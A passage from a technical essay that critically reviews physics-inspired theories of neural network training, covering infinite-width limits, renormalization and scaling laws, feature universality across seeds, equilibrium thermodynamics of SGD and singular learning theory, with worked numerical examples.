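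The derivations usually assume Gaussian inputs. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, show that for a broad class of models the limiting equations depend only on the means and variances of the data. They call this universality, and they use the word in nearly the same sense as physicists do.

Their result requires the noise in different inputs to be independent and equally strong, and the starting weights to be spread over many inputs. If every input is +1 or −1, a neuron with similar weights on 1,000 inputs receives a nearly Gaussian signal, by the central limit theorem, but a neuron with almost all its weight on one input receives a signal that takes essentially two values. Gheissari and Jagannath give an example in which starting with such concentrated weights changes the equations. Fluctuations around a fixed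 point can also depend on other details of the data.

### Infinitely wide networks

These results apply to networks with many inputs and few hidden neurons. Another way to simplify a network is to make its hidden layers infinitely wide.

In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, the output is the sum of each neuron's activation times a random output weight, divided by √n. The neurons are independent before training, so by the central limit theorem, when n is large, the outputs on any fixed set of inputs have an approximately joint Gaussian distribution over random seeds. Roberts (2021) points out in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* that this makes the description much shorter. For 100 inputs we need 5,050 variances and covariances, whereas for a general distribution the number of quantities grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

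Each covariance is an average over n neurons, so in a finite network it fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√n, or about 1.6% for 4,096 neurons. The output itself still differs from seed to seed, and only its distribution is predictable.

Under this scaling, training hardly changes any single neuron. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and training changes each output weight by about 1/64. The scaling divides each neuron's contribution by √4,096 = 64, so each weight change shifts the output by only about 1/4,096, but 4,096 shifts in the same direction add up to about 1. The neurons' activations also change by only about 1/64. As the layer gets wider, the changes to each neuron shrink towards zero, while the output still changes as much as the task requires. Theorists call this *lazy* training.

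How fast the outputs change depends on the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how strongly a training step on one input affects the output on another, for each pair of inputs. In the earlier network with two weights, *a* and *w*, the kernel was *a*² + *w*², which changed during training. In the lazy limit, the kernel is the same for every seed and stays constant during training, so the current outputs determine the later ones.

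The lazy limit gives a very clean macro-description, but we can calculate its kernel before training starts. The hidden layers supply a fixed set of random features, and as Roberts explains, training changes only the coefficients of a linear function of them. The description can leave out the details of the neurons because the hidden layers learn nothing, but interpretability researchers usually want to know what those layers have learned.

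*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes this conclusion. It argues that vanishing changes in many neurons can add up to a significant effect, and it defines features that evolve during training even in the lazy regime. The disagreement is partly about what to call a feature, since the paper accepts that each neuron's activation converges to its initial value.

### Letting the features change

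One remedy is to divide the output by n instead of √n, as *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains. With 4,096 neurons, the output now changes by 1 only if a typical neuron's contribution changes by about 1. This requires a larger learning rate, and the hidden features then change even in an infinitely wide network.

*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) studies a network that learns one task and then another, in an infinite-width limit where the network still learns features. In this limit, the neurons are statistically independent, and kernels describe the hidden layers without tracking individual neurons. The kernels change during training but follow the same path for every random seed. A very wide network can therefore have a predictable macro-description outside the lazy limit too.

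The new description leaves out the neurons, but it is much larger, so it doesn't give us a short account of what they learned. It has to record how similar the hidden activations are for every pair of training examples and every pair of training times. For 100 examples and 1,000 steps, that is about five billion numbers per layer. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) notes that the number of order parameters in such theories grows with the numbers of samples and time steps.

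Deep networks need further adjustments because dividing by n at every layer can make the signals or gradients vanish. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) describes a family of scalings, called μP, that avoids this, and reports that features can keep changing even as the number of layers goes to infinity. With these scalings, engineers can also choose settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reuse them on a larger one, which is some evidence that the limits are relevant to real networks.

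Simon and colleagues list limits of this kind as counterparts of the thermodynamic limit in physics. But a network theorist also has to choose how the output and the learning rate scale with width, and this choice determines whether the features change. A network with 4,096 neurons per layer could be approximated by either limit, so we need to measure how much its features change to decide which limit fits better.

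Roberts instead keeps the width n finite, starting from the infinite-width Gaussian distribution and adding corrections in powers of 1/n. The leading correction describes interactions among four neurons and allows the features to change. Its size depends on the ratio of depth to width, which must be above zero for the features to change but small enough to limit differences between seeds.

The corrections also lengthen the description. The number of quantities grows as the square of the number of inputs in the Gaussian theory, and as the fourth power once the leading correction is included. For 100 inputs, this means millions of quantities instead of thousands. Even then, the leading correction may not be enough. *Lecture notes* (2026) cites a result that feature learning in deep linear networks affects the loss on new data only at second order or beyond.

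*Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) studies networks whose width grows along with the amount of data. It finds that in this limit the pairwise statistics of the hidden features are the same as in an infinitely wide network that has learned no features. But other macro-variables, which combine many small changes, still show a finite effect of learning. A researcher who measured only the pairwise statistics could wrongly conclude that training had left the hidden layer unchanged.

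Zhou and colleagues let the width grow with the number of inputs instead. Saad and Solla's method then no longer compresses the network. With 50 inputs and 200 hidden neurons in both teacher and student, the student has 10,000 hidden-layer weights, but the method has to track 40,000 overlaps between student and teacher neurons alone.

Early in training, Zhou and colleagues can replace these overlaps with four changing numbers. Two are the sum of the overlaps between student and teacher neurons and the sum of their squares. The other two are the same sums for pairs of student neurons. This works if the overlaps have a Gaussian distribution. Zhou and colleagues assume this rather than prove it, but their predicted loss closely matches their simulations. The four numbers track how well the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function.

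At this stage the student can match both parts without any of its neurons resembling a teacher neuron, because many different sets of hidden neurons produce the same quadratic function. If the activation function is itself quadratic, there is nothing more to learn, and the four numbers describe training until the loss reaches zero.

For most other activation functions, the student neurons eventually specialize. Some overlaps become large, the distribution stops being Gaussian, and the four numbers no longer predict the loss. Zhou and colleagues can still estimate when specialization begins. If the next part of the function to learn is cubic, doubling both the width and the number of inputs at a fixed learning rate delays specialization by a factor of about 5.7, apart from a logarithmic correction. Their simulations follow the predicted timing in networks with up to 560 inputs and 560 hidden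 neurons. But they have no small closed set of macro-variables that describes the network while individual neurons are acquiring their features.

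## Do separately trained networks form universality classes?

A macro-description of one network is more useful if it also fits other separately trained networks. Researchers often call networks "universal", but they use the word for three different claims. Some mean that error falls in a similar way across very different networks as the training data grow. Others mean that similar features recur in separately trained networks. A physicist would mean that different networks flow to the same fixed point under renormalization. Similar error curves or features do not establish a shared fixed point, because networks can become alike for other reasons.

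### Power laws in the amount of data

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a network's error depends on its size or on the amount of training data. It is usually a power law. For example, if the error is proportional to P^(−0.25) for P training examples, 16 times as much data halves the error. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel note in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* that these laws hold under many changes of architecture and training method, which they take as a hint of universality.

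The simplest version of their theory already gives a power law. It describes an infinitely wide, lazy network, whose hidden layers barely change during training. Random networks tend to give similar outputs on similar inputs, and the network's *kernel* is the covariance, across random networks, of the outputs for each pair of inputs. Any function of the inputs is a sum of *modes*, which are patterns of output chosen so that random networks contain independent amounts of each. We number the modes in order of decreasing variance λ_k. For many real datasets, λ_k is roughly proportional to k^(−1−α), where α is a positive constant.

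After training on P examples, the average network reproduces a fraction

λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of mode k of the correct function, where κ is the amount of noise in training. For example, suppose λ_k = 1/k², so that α = 1, and P/κ = 10⁴. The network then learns 99% of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 1% of mode 1,000. (The sentence after this formula in the paper appears to have the learned and unlearned modes the wrong way round.) The half-learned mode is

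k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)),

which is 100 here. Four times as much data would move it to 200.

Suppose the squared size of the modes in the correct function falls as k^(−1−β). The unlearned part is then mostly in the modes beyond k_P and contributes an error proportional to (P/κ)^(−β/(1+α)). Random differences between training runs add a second error term with exponent −α/(1+α).

Both terms are power laws, and we derived them without renormalization. If two architectures have kernels with the same α and β on the same data, their errors fall with the same exponents. Agreement between measured scaling laws might therefore reflect the data and the task, so it doesn't show that the networks share a fixed point the way carbon dioxide and xenon do.

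### Removing the modes a network has not learned

Renormalization becomes useful when the modes affect one another, as they do in a network of finite width or with a loss other than squared error. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent these effects with an interaction of strength U that couples every mode to every other. They use a mode's rank in the kernel as the scale. At each step, they remove the highest-numbered modes, adjust the parameters of the rest to account for the removed modes' influence, and renumber the rest so that the list runs up to its old maximum. They stop at k_P, when they have removed all the modes that the network cannot learn from its data.

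If we remove the upper half of the modes in the example, mode 100 becomes mode 200. That mode must stay half-learned, so P/κ must rise from 10⁴ to 4 × 10⁴. Because P/κ grows as modes are removed, it is relevant in the physicist's sense.

The interaction also grows, but its effects grow by different factors. In a magnet, each departure from a fixed point grows by a power of the rescaling factor, called its *scaling dimension*. The interaction in a network multiplies modes in matching pairs. The average values of a pair contribute one more power of the rescaling factor than its random fluctuations do, because fluctuations in different modes are independent. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore give the interaction a *scaling interval*, which runs from 2β − 1 to 2β. With α = 1 and β = 2, removing half the modes multiplies the interaction's effects by between 8 and 16. An interaction is clearly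 relevant if its whole interval is positive and clearly irrelevant if it is all negative. If the interval contains both positive and negative values, some of the interaction's effects grow and others shrink.

The fixed point is at U = 0, where the outputs have the Gaussian distribution of an infinitely wide network, called a *Gaussian process*. Because U grows as we remove modes, the flow leads away from this point. But with more data the network can learn more modes, so we remove fewer and U grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore behave more alike as their training data increase, and both approach the Gaussian process.

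This is much closer to physics than a fitted power law is, since it has a fixed point and a rule for which differences matter. But unlike the differences between magnets and fluids, which fade as we look at larger scales, the differences between these networks fade as we include finer modes. The limit they approach is lazy, meaning that features barely change during training, so the theory may explain why errors become similar, but it gives no reason to expect trained networks to contain the same features.

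The approach to the limit can be very slow. Peraza Coppola and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 0.3 in their simulations. With these values, the ratio of the largest correction to the error shrinks as P^(−1/6), so reducing that ratio tenfold takes a million times as much data. They warn that such corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the flow equations by simulating their model with 1,000 training examples. They then calculated settings with which 500 examples should give the same average error in each mode the two systems share, and the simulations matched the prediction. The theory covers only weakly non-linear networks with strong regularization, meaning a strong penalty or noise that keeps a network from fitting its data closely. Its approximations also give the same error on training data as on new data, so it can't describe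 a network that memorizes. They leave a quantitative comparison with real scaling laws to later work.

### Merging the neurons of a network that groks

In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues treat this change as a phase transition and try to calculate its critical exponents.

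Chen and colleagues train networks on addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around to 0 at 97, so 60 + 50 = 13. Each network has 500 hidden neurons and trains on half of the possible sums. In 30 runs with different seeds and halves of the data, test accuracy reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It rose fastest at epoch 145, which they treat as the critical point. They use training time in place of temperature and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) in place of a magnetic field.

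Hidden neurons have no positions, so there are no neighbours to merge. Chen and colleagues calculate a coupling between every pair of neurons, which is large if the two respond to the same examples and have similar output weights. They then arrange the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones tend to be close, and merge adjacent pairs, which turns 500 neurons into 250 blocks. They summarize the result with two numbers, the average coupling strengths between nearest neighbours and between second neighbours.

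Chen and colleagues calculated both numbers before and after merging for 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, and fitted a linear map from the old pair to the new. The map multiplies small differences by 1.57 along one eigenvector and by −1.62 along the other. They used standard renormalization formulas to convert these factors into five exponents, then compared the exponents with direct estimates from training.

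| Quantity whose exponent is estimated | Direct estimate | From merging neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the training loss between runs | 0.549 | 0.556 |
| Change in the total squared weights | 0.545 | 0.503 |
| Variance of the total squared weights between runs | 0.480 | 0.438 |
| Width of the transition as the clock gets larger | 1.400 | 1.444 |
| Response of the squared weights to weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 |

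The agreement is within 10% in every row, but it depends on how the blocks are rescaled. Chen and colleagues describe a block by the mean of its two neurons' squared weights, so the coupling between two blocks is the sum of four couplings between neurons. If they used the sum of the squared weights instead, the block couplings would be a quarter as large and the growth factors would be 0.39 and −0.40, so both directions would shrink. In the hierarchical spin model, the need for a sensible limit at the critical point determined the rescaling factor. Chen and colleagues instead fit their map around epoch 145, without showing that merging leaves the couplings there unchanged, as it would at a fixed point.

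The fit also uses little data. It gives most weight to configurations near the centre, and five of the 65 carry 97% of the total. That is equivalent to about 2.3 equally weighted configurations, but the fit has to determine three constants for each of the two block couplings. The direct estimates in the first three rows come from three different stretches of training. In each stretch, the distance from epoch 145 varies by only a factor of about three, and many curves resemble a power law over such a short range.

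Arranging the neurons in a line is also questionable. One of the formulas relating the exponents assumes short-range interactions, but couplings between the closest neurons are only 2.1 times as strong as those between the farthest. Chen and colleagues show that this decline with distance disappears when the neurons are in random order. However, their method of arranging neurons itself puts strongly coupled ones close together, so a better control would be to shuffle the couplings and then arrange the neurons by the same method.

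Even if we accept the exponents, they don't establish a universality class. Members of a class differ in details that shrink under renormalization, but both directions in this fit grow. The fit keeps only two couplings, so it can't show whether any others shrink. All the networks also have the same architecture. Repeating the measurements with a different activation function, or with a transformer, could test whether the exponents stay the same.

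### The same features from different seeds

If networks learn the same features and combine them in the same way, an interpretability researcher who understands one network knows a good deal about the next. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of this universality hypothesis. The strong version is that similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, while the weak version is that they follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

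They trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example by adding hours on a clock or working out the result of two successive rearrangements of five objects. The networks represented each element as a matrix, multiplied the matrices and compared the product with each possible answer. On a clock with 113 hours, a network can represent the number a as a rotation by a/113 of a turn. The rotation for a followed by the rotation for b then gives the rotation for a + b. A rotation by 5a/113 of a turn works equally well, as do many others.

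The networks used this method for every group and architecture Chughtai and colleagues tried. But which matrices the networks learned, how many, and in what order depended on the seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that this is evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Few individual neurons recur across separately trained language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five networks that differed only in their random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens (pieces of text) and found the neuron in each other network whose activations correlated best with it. They then subtracted the best correlation achieved by random mixtures of that network's neurons. In one medium-sized model, the difference exceeded 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%).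 In a smaller model, the share was 4.16%.

These few neurons were usually easy to interpret. One activated when the previous token contained a comma, and another activated in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that their share rose from under 5% to nearly 6% during training. It also reports, surprisingly, that removing all the other neurons changed the models' predictions very little. If that result holds up, most of the neurons' contribution to the predictions comes from the ones that recur.

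A feature may also be spread over many neurons. *Sparse autoencoders* look for such features by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions they find depend on the dictionary's size. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an average of 93.3% of features had a match with a dictionary of 15 entries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of features with 512 entries, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768.

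These percentages don't compare separately trained networks, because the researchers changed only the autoencoder's seed. A mismatch shows that the measuring method is unstable, and a match doesn't show that another network has the feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also retrains autoencoders from different seeds, and its title suggests that the space the features span is more stable than the features themselves. Different directions can span the same space, just as a page's diagonals span the same plane as its edges.

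*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares separately trained networks and finds that their features match after one network's activations are rotated. This is a reasonable meaning of "the same features", but a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers and can align any two sets of features that have the same angles between them, whatever the features respond to. The match is therefore convincing only if the rotation also aligns features that weren't used to choose it. *Embryology of a Language Model* mentions a related tension between finding what different seeds share and still being able to see real differences between them.

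### Do whole representations converge?

We can compare two networks without matching their features by checking whether they represent the same inputs as similar. Both might represent a cat as close to a dog and far from a lorry, even if no neuron in one resembles a neuron in the other. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some process images and others text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

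*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that much of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Wider networks get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deep networks. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the highest score would tend to be larger for the deeper networks even if every score were random. After correcting for both effects, the paper finds little evidence that the overall geometry converges, but models still increasingly agree on which inputs are close neighbours.

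This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over layers can remove the global trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while the usual global scores use distances. Networks might represent the same inputs as related across the whole dataset but place them at different distances from each other.

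The most detailed evidence on what recurs across networks comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They gave 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and used 50 dimensions to summarize the similarities between images in each model. They then scored each dimension by how well it matched dimensions in the other models, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match everywhere. The highest score was 0.54. A perfect score was not realistic, because repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave about 0.84.

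Human raters found the shared dimensions much easier to interpret. Of the dimensions with the highest scores, 80% grouped images by a meaningful category such as animals or food, sometimes along with a similar appearance, while raters could find no pattern in 78% of those with the lowest scores. But the model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to each model's similarities as the shared ones. A description that kept only the shared dimensions would leave out a large part of how each model represents images, and Mahner and colleagues don't show that this part is irrelevant to what the models do.

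### Shared data without a fixed point

A small linear network shows how data can produce the same feature from every seed. Suppose the network must reconstruct two independent inputs after passing them through one hidden neuron. If the inputs have variances 4 and 1, the network does best by keeping the first, which leaves an average squared error of 1, whereas keeping the second would leave 4. Training leads to this solution from almost any starting weights. If both variances are 1, every direction is equally good and the seed determines which one the neuron keeps. We can explain both the agreement and the disagreement between seeds from the data and the loss, without removing detail step by step.

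The clock networks resemble the case with equal variances, because many rotations work equally well for addition and the seed affects which ones a network uses. Language is more like the case with unequal variances, at least for common patterns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares how transformers, two kinds of recurrent network and classical word embeddings represent numbers. Word embeddings assign each word a list of numbers, without using a deep network. All four learned features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as one might expect from text in which numbers are written in base ten. An explanation based on which words and numbers occur together in text covers all four, whereas one based on the flow of a deep network would not cover the word embeddings.

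Shared architecture can also make networks alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using a similarity score that equals 1 if two networks have the same geometry apart from rotation and overall size. The score was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones, so training made them less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to common architecture and common statistics in the data. In Mahner and colleagues' study, by contrast, untrained networks scored close to zero. The two studies don't directly conflict, because they used different measures and kinds of network, but they show that a similarity score means little unless untrained networks are scored the same way for comparison.

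Mahner and colleagues also found that differences in training data did not explain which dimensions recur. Shared data could still explain it, because large collections of photographs have a lot in common (cats look alike in all of them), and comparing such collections can rule out only the effect of their differences. The images used to compare the networks also matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and the inputs, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations align.

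The number features in *Convergent Evolution* all had the same periods, but only some models arranged them so that a linear function could compute a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The architecture, the optimizer (the rule for updating weights) and the way the model splits text into tokens affected this arrangement, as well as the data.

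## Does equilibrium reasoning apply to training?

A physicist can calculate the properties of a gas at equilibrium without following its molecules, because the probability of each microstate depends only on its energy and the temperature. If the same were true of trained networks, with the loss in place of energy, we could use the loss to work out which weights training is likely to reach. This is true for a kind of training that engineers rarely use.

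### Training with uniform noise

Suppose that at each step we move the weights a short way down the gradient and then give them a small random push, equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space. Physicists call this *Langevin dynamics*. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* uses it together with weight decay, which stops the weights from wandering off along directions that don't affect the loss. After a long time, the probability of finding a particular set of weights θ is proportional to

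e^(−E(θ)/T),

where E is the loss plus the weight-decay penalty and T is the strength of the noise. This is the *Boltzmann distribution*, which also gives the probabilities of the micro-states of a gas at temperature T (in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1).

Free energy and entropy are then well defined. For example, suppose a single weight w has two valleys with equally low floors, where E rises from the floor as ½hw². The curvature h is 1 in the wide valley and 100 in the narrow one. The weight's variance within a valley is T/h, so at T = 0.01 it is 0.01 in the wide valley and 0.0001 in the narrow one. The weight's spread is therefore ten times as large in the wide valley, and in the long run training spends ten times as long there. The two valleys would be equally probable if the narrow one's floor were lower by 0.023. The free energy U − TS, where U is the average of E and S is the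 entropy, accounts for both depth and width, and the Boltzmann distribution minimizes it.

The variance also predicts how the weight responds to a force. A steady force f moves the weight's average position by f/h, which is f times the variance divided by T. We can therefore measure a weight's stiffness from its fluctuations, without applying a force. This is an example of the *fluctuation–response relation*, which holds for systems at equilibrium.

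### Noise from small batches of data

In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, each step uses the gradient for a small random batch of examples. The noise is the difference between that gradient and the gradient for the whole dataset, so its strength depends on the direction in weight space and on the current weights.

If the noise grows in proportion to h, it is 100 times as strong in the narrow valley. This exactly offsets the stronger pull towards the floor, so the variance is 0.01 in both valleys. Someone inferring stiffness from these fluctuations would conclude that the two valleys are equally stiff, although the narrow one is 100 times as stiff.

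Noise of this kind also changes which valley training is likely to end in. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, found that noise that follows the curvature favours flat minima exponentially, whereas uniform noise favours them only by a power of the curvature. Roughly, the rate at which the weights escape from a valley contains the factor e^(−b/T), where b is the height of the barrier and T is the strength of the noise. If b is 0.1, this factor is about 0.00005 at T = 0.01, but 0.9 if the noise is 100 times as strong. Noise that follows the curvature is stronger in narrow valleys, so the weights escape from them easily but hardly ever leave wide ones.

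Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) gave an early general treatment in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*. They defined an effective energy from the long-run distribution of the weights and proved that it equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. In the small image classifiers they examined, the noise was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the dimensions. So the weights that training visits most often are not generally minima of the loss.

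Uneven noise can also keep the weights circulating. For example, a system might move around a ring of three states, clockwise with probability 2/3 and anticlockwise with probability 1/3. It spends a third of its time in each state, just as it would with even odds, so you can't detect the circulation from the long-run probabilities. But a film of it would look different played backwards, which is never true at equilibrium. Physicists measure this difference with the *entropy production*, the average logarithm of the ratio between a path's probability and that of its reverse. In this example it is 0.23 per step. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how stochastic gradient descent can reach a steady state like this, with currents that persist after the loss has levelled off.

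Chaudhari and Soatto looked for circulation in a small network trained for 100,000 epochs on shrunken images of digits. They found slow oscillations in the weights, and correlations that lasted far longer than independent random steps would produce. A slow drift could produce similar results, so the experiment is stronger evidence against simple equilibrium than for closed loops.

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, measured how fluctuation relates to flatness. They trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and followed the 2,500 weights between those layers for ten epochs late in training. For each main direction of movement, they compared the variance of the weights with the width of the valley, defined as the distance over which the loss stays below e times its minimum. At equilibrium, a direction twice as wide should have four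 times the variance. In their measurements it had about one-sixteenth the variance, across several batch sizes and learning rates.

They attribute this to weaker noise in flat directions, although their theory predicts only a fourfold reduction. The theory also assumes that the pull towards the valley floor is too slow to matter over ten epochs, so the weights may not have had time to settle. But uniform noise couldn't explain the result, because over a short period it would spread the weights equally in all directions.

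### Recent thermodynamic accounts

Researchers have still looked for thermodynamic laws of training. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva et al., 2025) studies networks whose output stays the same if we multiply all the weights by a positive constant. Many modern networks have layers that give most of their weights this property. If we treat the weights as a vector of length r, the gradient is perpendicular to that vector, so each noisy step increases r slightly, while weight decay reduces it.

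With learning rate η, weight decay δ, d weights and noise of variance σ²/r² in each direction, a step adds about η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r² and weight decay removes about 2ηδr². These balance when

r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2δ).

If δ is the pressure and r²/2 is the volume, a suitable definition of temperature turns this into the ideal gas law, with (d − 1)/2 as the gas constant.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier with 43,692 weights, which they trained for a million steps at each of many settings. The length r followed the formula closely except when both the learning rate and the weight decay were large. They also checked a *Maxwell relation*, a thermodynamic equation that here connects the entropy to the learning rate and weight decay. Its two sides agreed to within about 3%.

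The Maxwell relation adds little to the first result. The entropy is the sum of one part for the direction of the weight vector and another for its length. If the distribution of directions depends on the learning rate and weight decay only through their product, the relation follows from the formula for r, whatever that distribution looks like. Agreement with the relation therefore doesn't show that the loss acts as an energy. Sadrtdinov and colleagues accept that the loss doesn't act as one in real networks, where the noise is uneven and the effective energy is unknown, so they could directly check only two of their four predictions there.

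The learning rate controls the size of the noise, as a temperature would, but it also controls how fast the weights move down the gradient. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, therefore warn against calling it a temperature. They trained a small transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, and after 1,000 steps they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. At the higher rate, the transformer's weight updates fluctuated less, while a linear model's fluctuated more.

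Their explanation is that finite steps act, to a first approximation, like an extra term (η/4)|∇L|² in the loss, which pushes training towards regions with small gradients. The linear model has only one minimum, so it cannot move to a region with smaller gradients, but the transformer can. Ziyin and colleagues show that the same term measures the irreversibility of training. For example, if the loss is ½w² and η is 0.1, one step takes w from 1 to 0.9, and a second step with the sign of η reversed takes it to 0.99, not back to 1.

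### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* starts from an equilibrium distribution instead of deriving one from stochastic gradient descent. It describes Bayesian learning, in which we assign a probability to every set of weights before seeing any data (the *prior*) and multiply it by the probability that those weights give to the n training examples. The *posterior* is proportional to this product. If the loss L is the average negative logarithm of the probability of an example, the product is the prior times e^(−nL), so the posterior is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature 1/n.

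*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) cites Watanabe's formula for the free energy of the region around a minimum w*. Without its smaller terms, the formula is

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n.

Here λ is the *local learning coefficient*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a practical estimate of it. For small ε, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum scales as ε to the power λ. If the loss is w², for example, w can be up to √ε on either side of zero, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, λ is only ¼. If the loss is (u + v)², u and v can change by opposite amounts without changing the loss, and λ is ½ for the two weights together. If the data fix all d of a model's weights, λ is d/2, but networks can have a much smaller λ.

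With n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose excess loss is at most about 1/n. By this definition, the volume of these weights is roughly n to the power −λ, which contributes the second term in the formula, λ ln n, to the free energy.

The two terms can favour different solutions. Suppose one solution's loss is higher than another's by 0.01 and its coefficient is lower by 50. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to its free energy but the lower coefficient subtracts 345, so it gets more posterior weight. With 100,000 examples, the loss adds 1,000 and the coefficient subtracts only 576, so the other solution gets more weight. If the losses are equal, the solution with the lower coefficient gets more weight, as *Patterning* (2026) notes.

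We can use this formula to predict where stochastic gradient descent ends up only if we assume that training visits distant solutions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) treats Bayesian learning and the endpoint of a gradient-descent run as different methods, and says the Bayesian one is the best understood for such models.

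Measuring λ at a trained network doesn't require training itself to have reached equilibrium, because λ depends only on the loss near the trained weights. Researchers usually start from those weights, run gradient steps with added uniform noise and a pull back towards the start, and average the rise in loss. This artificial process does have to reach equilibrium, but only in a small neighbourhood of the trained weights.

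Even this can be hard to achieve. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the method on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. They first intervened on its 144 components to identify 26 that help it predict closing brackets. With standard settings, the sampling process moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. They therefore accepted only samples that nearly preserved the predictions.

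Within that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and the next correction was typically about 0.03%. The estimate in effect counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, so it also had no single value independent of that threshold. Lowering the threshold 100-fold raised the count about 16-fold. There was no gap between large and small curvatures, so no separation of scales showed where to set the threshold.

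Ji and colleagues also compared the geometry with what each component does. In the final model, the rank correlation between a component's estimated coefficient and the effect of removing it was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Across 154 checkpoints from training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its own effect and 0.50 with changes in the median effect of all components, so total curvature mostly tracked the model's general development. The count of directions was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growing effects of the 26 components in the bracket circuit.

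### Susceptibilities of a language model

The *susceptibility* of a magnet is the change in its magnetization per unit of a weak external field. At equilibrium, a physicist can calculate it from the magnet's fluctuations without applying a field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, adapt this to networks. In place of the field, they use a small change in the data, such as making one token slightly more common in one context. For one component, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), they consider the average rise in loss when only that component's weights vary. The response is how much this average shifts when the data changes.

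Baker and colleagues sample weights near the trained ones, using uniform noise, rather than retraining the network on the changed data. They then calculate how the overall loss and the loss on the chosen token vary together. This calculation uses the fluctuation–response relation, which does not hold under the noise in ordinary training, so it is reliable only if the sampling comes close to a local equilibrium. They say that the effect of the sampling settings is still poorly understood.

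Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with three million weights and 16 attention heads. The largest pattern in the susceptibilities was common to all the heads and reflected the boundaries between words. It explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the *induction circuit*, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, from the rest. Earlier experiments that switched heads off had identified the same circuit. The method recovered it in all four networks they trained from different seeds.

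*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using a language model with 14 million weights. It found 510 clusters of tokens with similar responses. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fell into different clusters, while "will", "must" and "should" shared a cluster. About half the clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger model.

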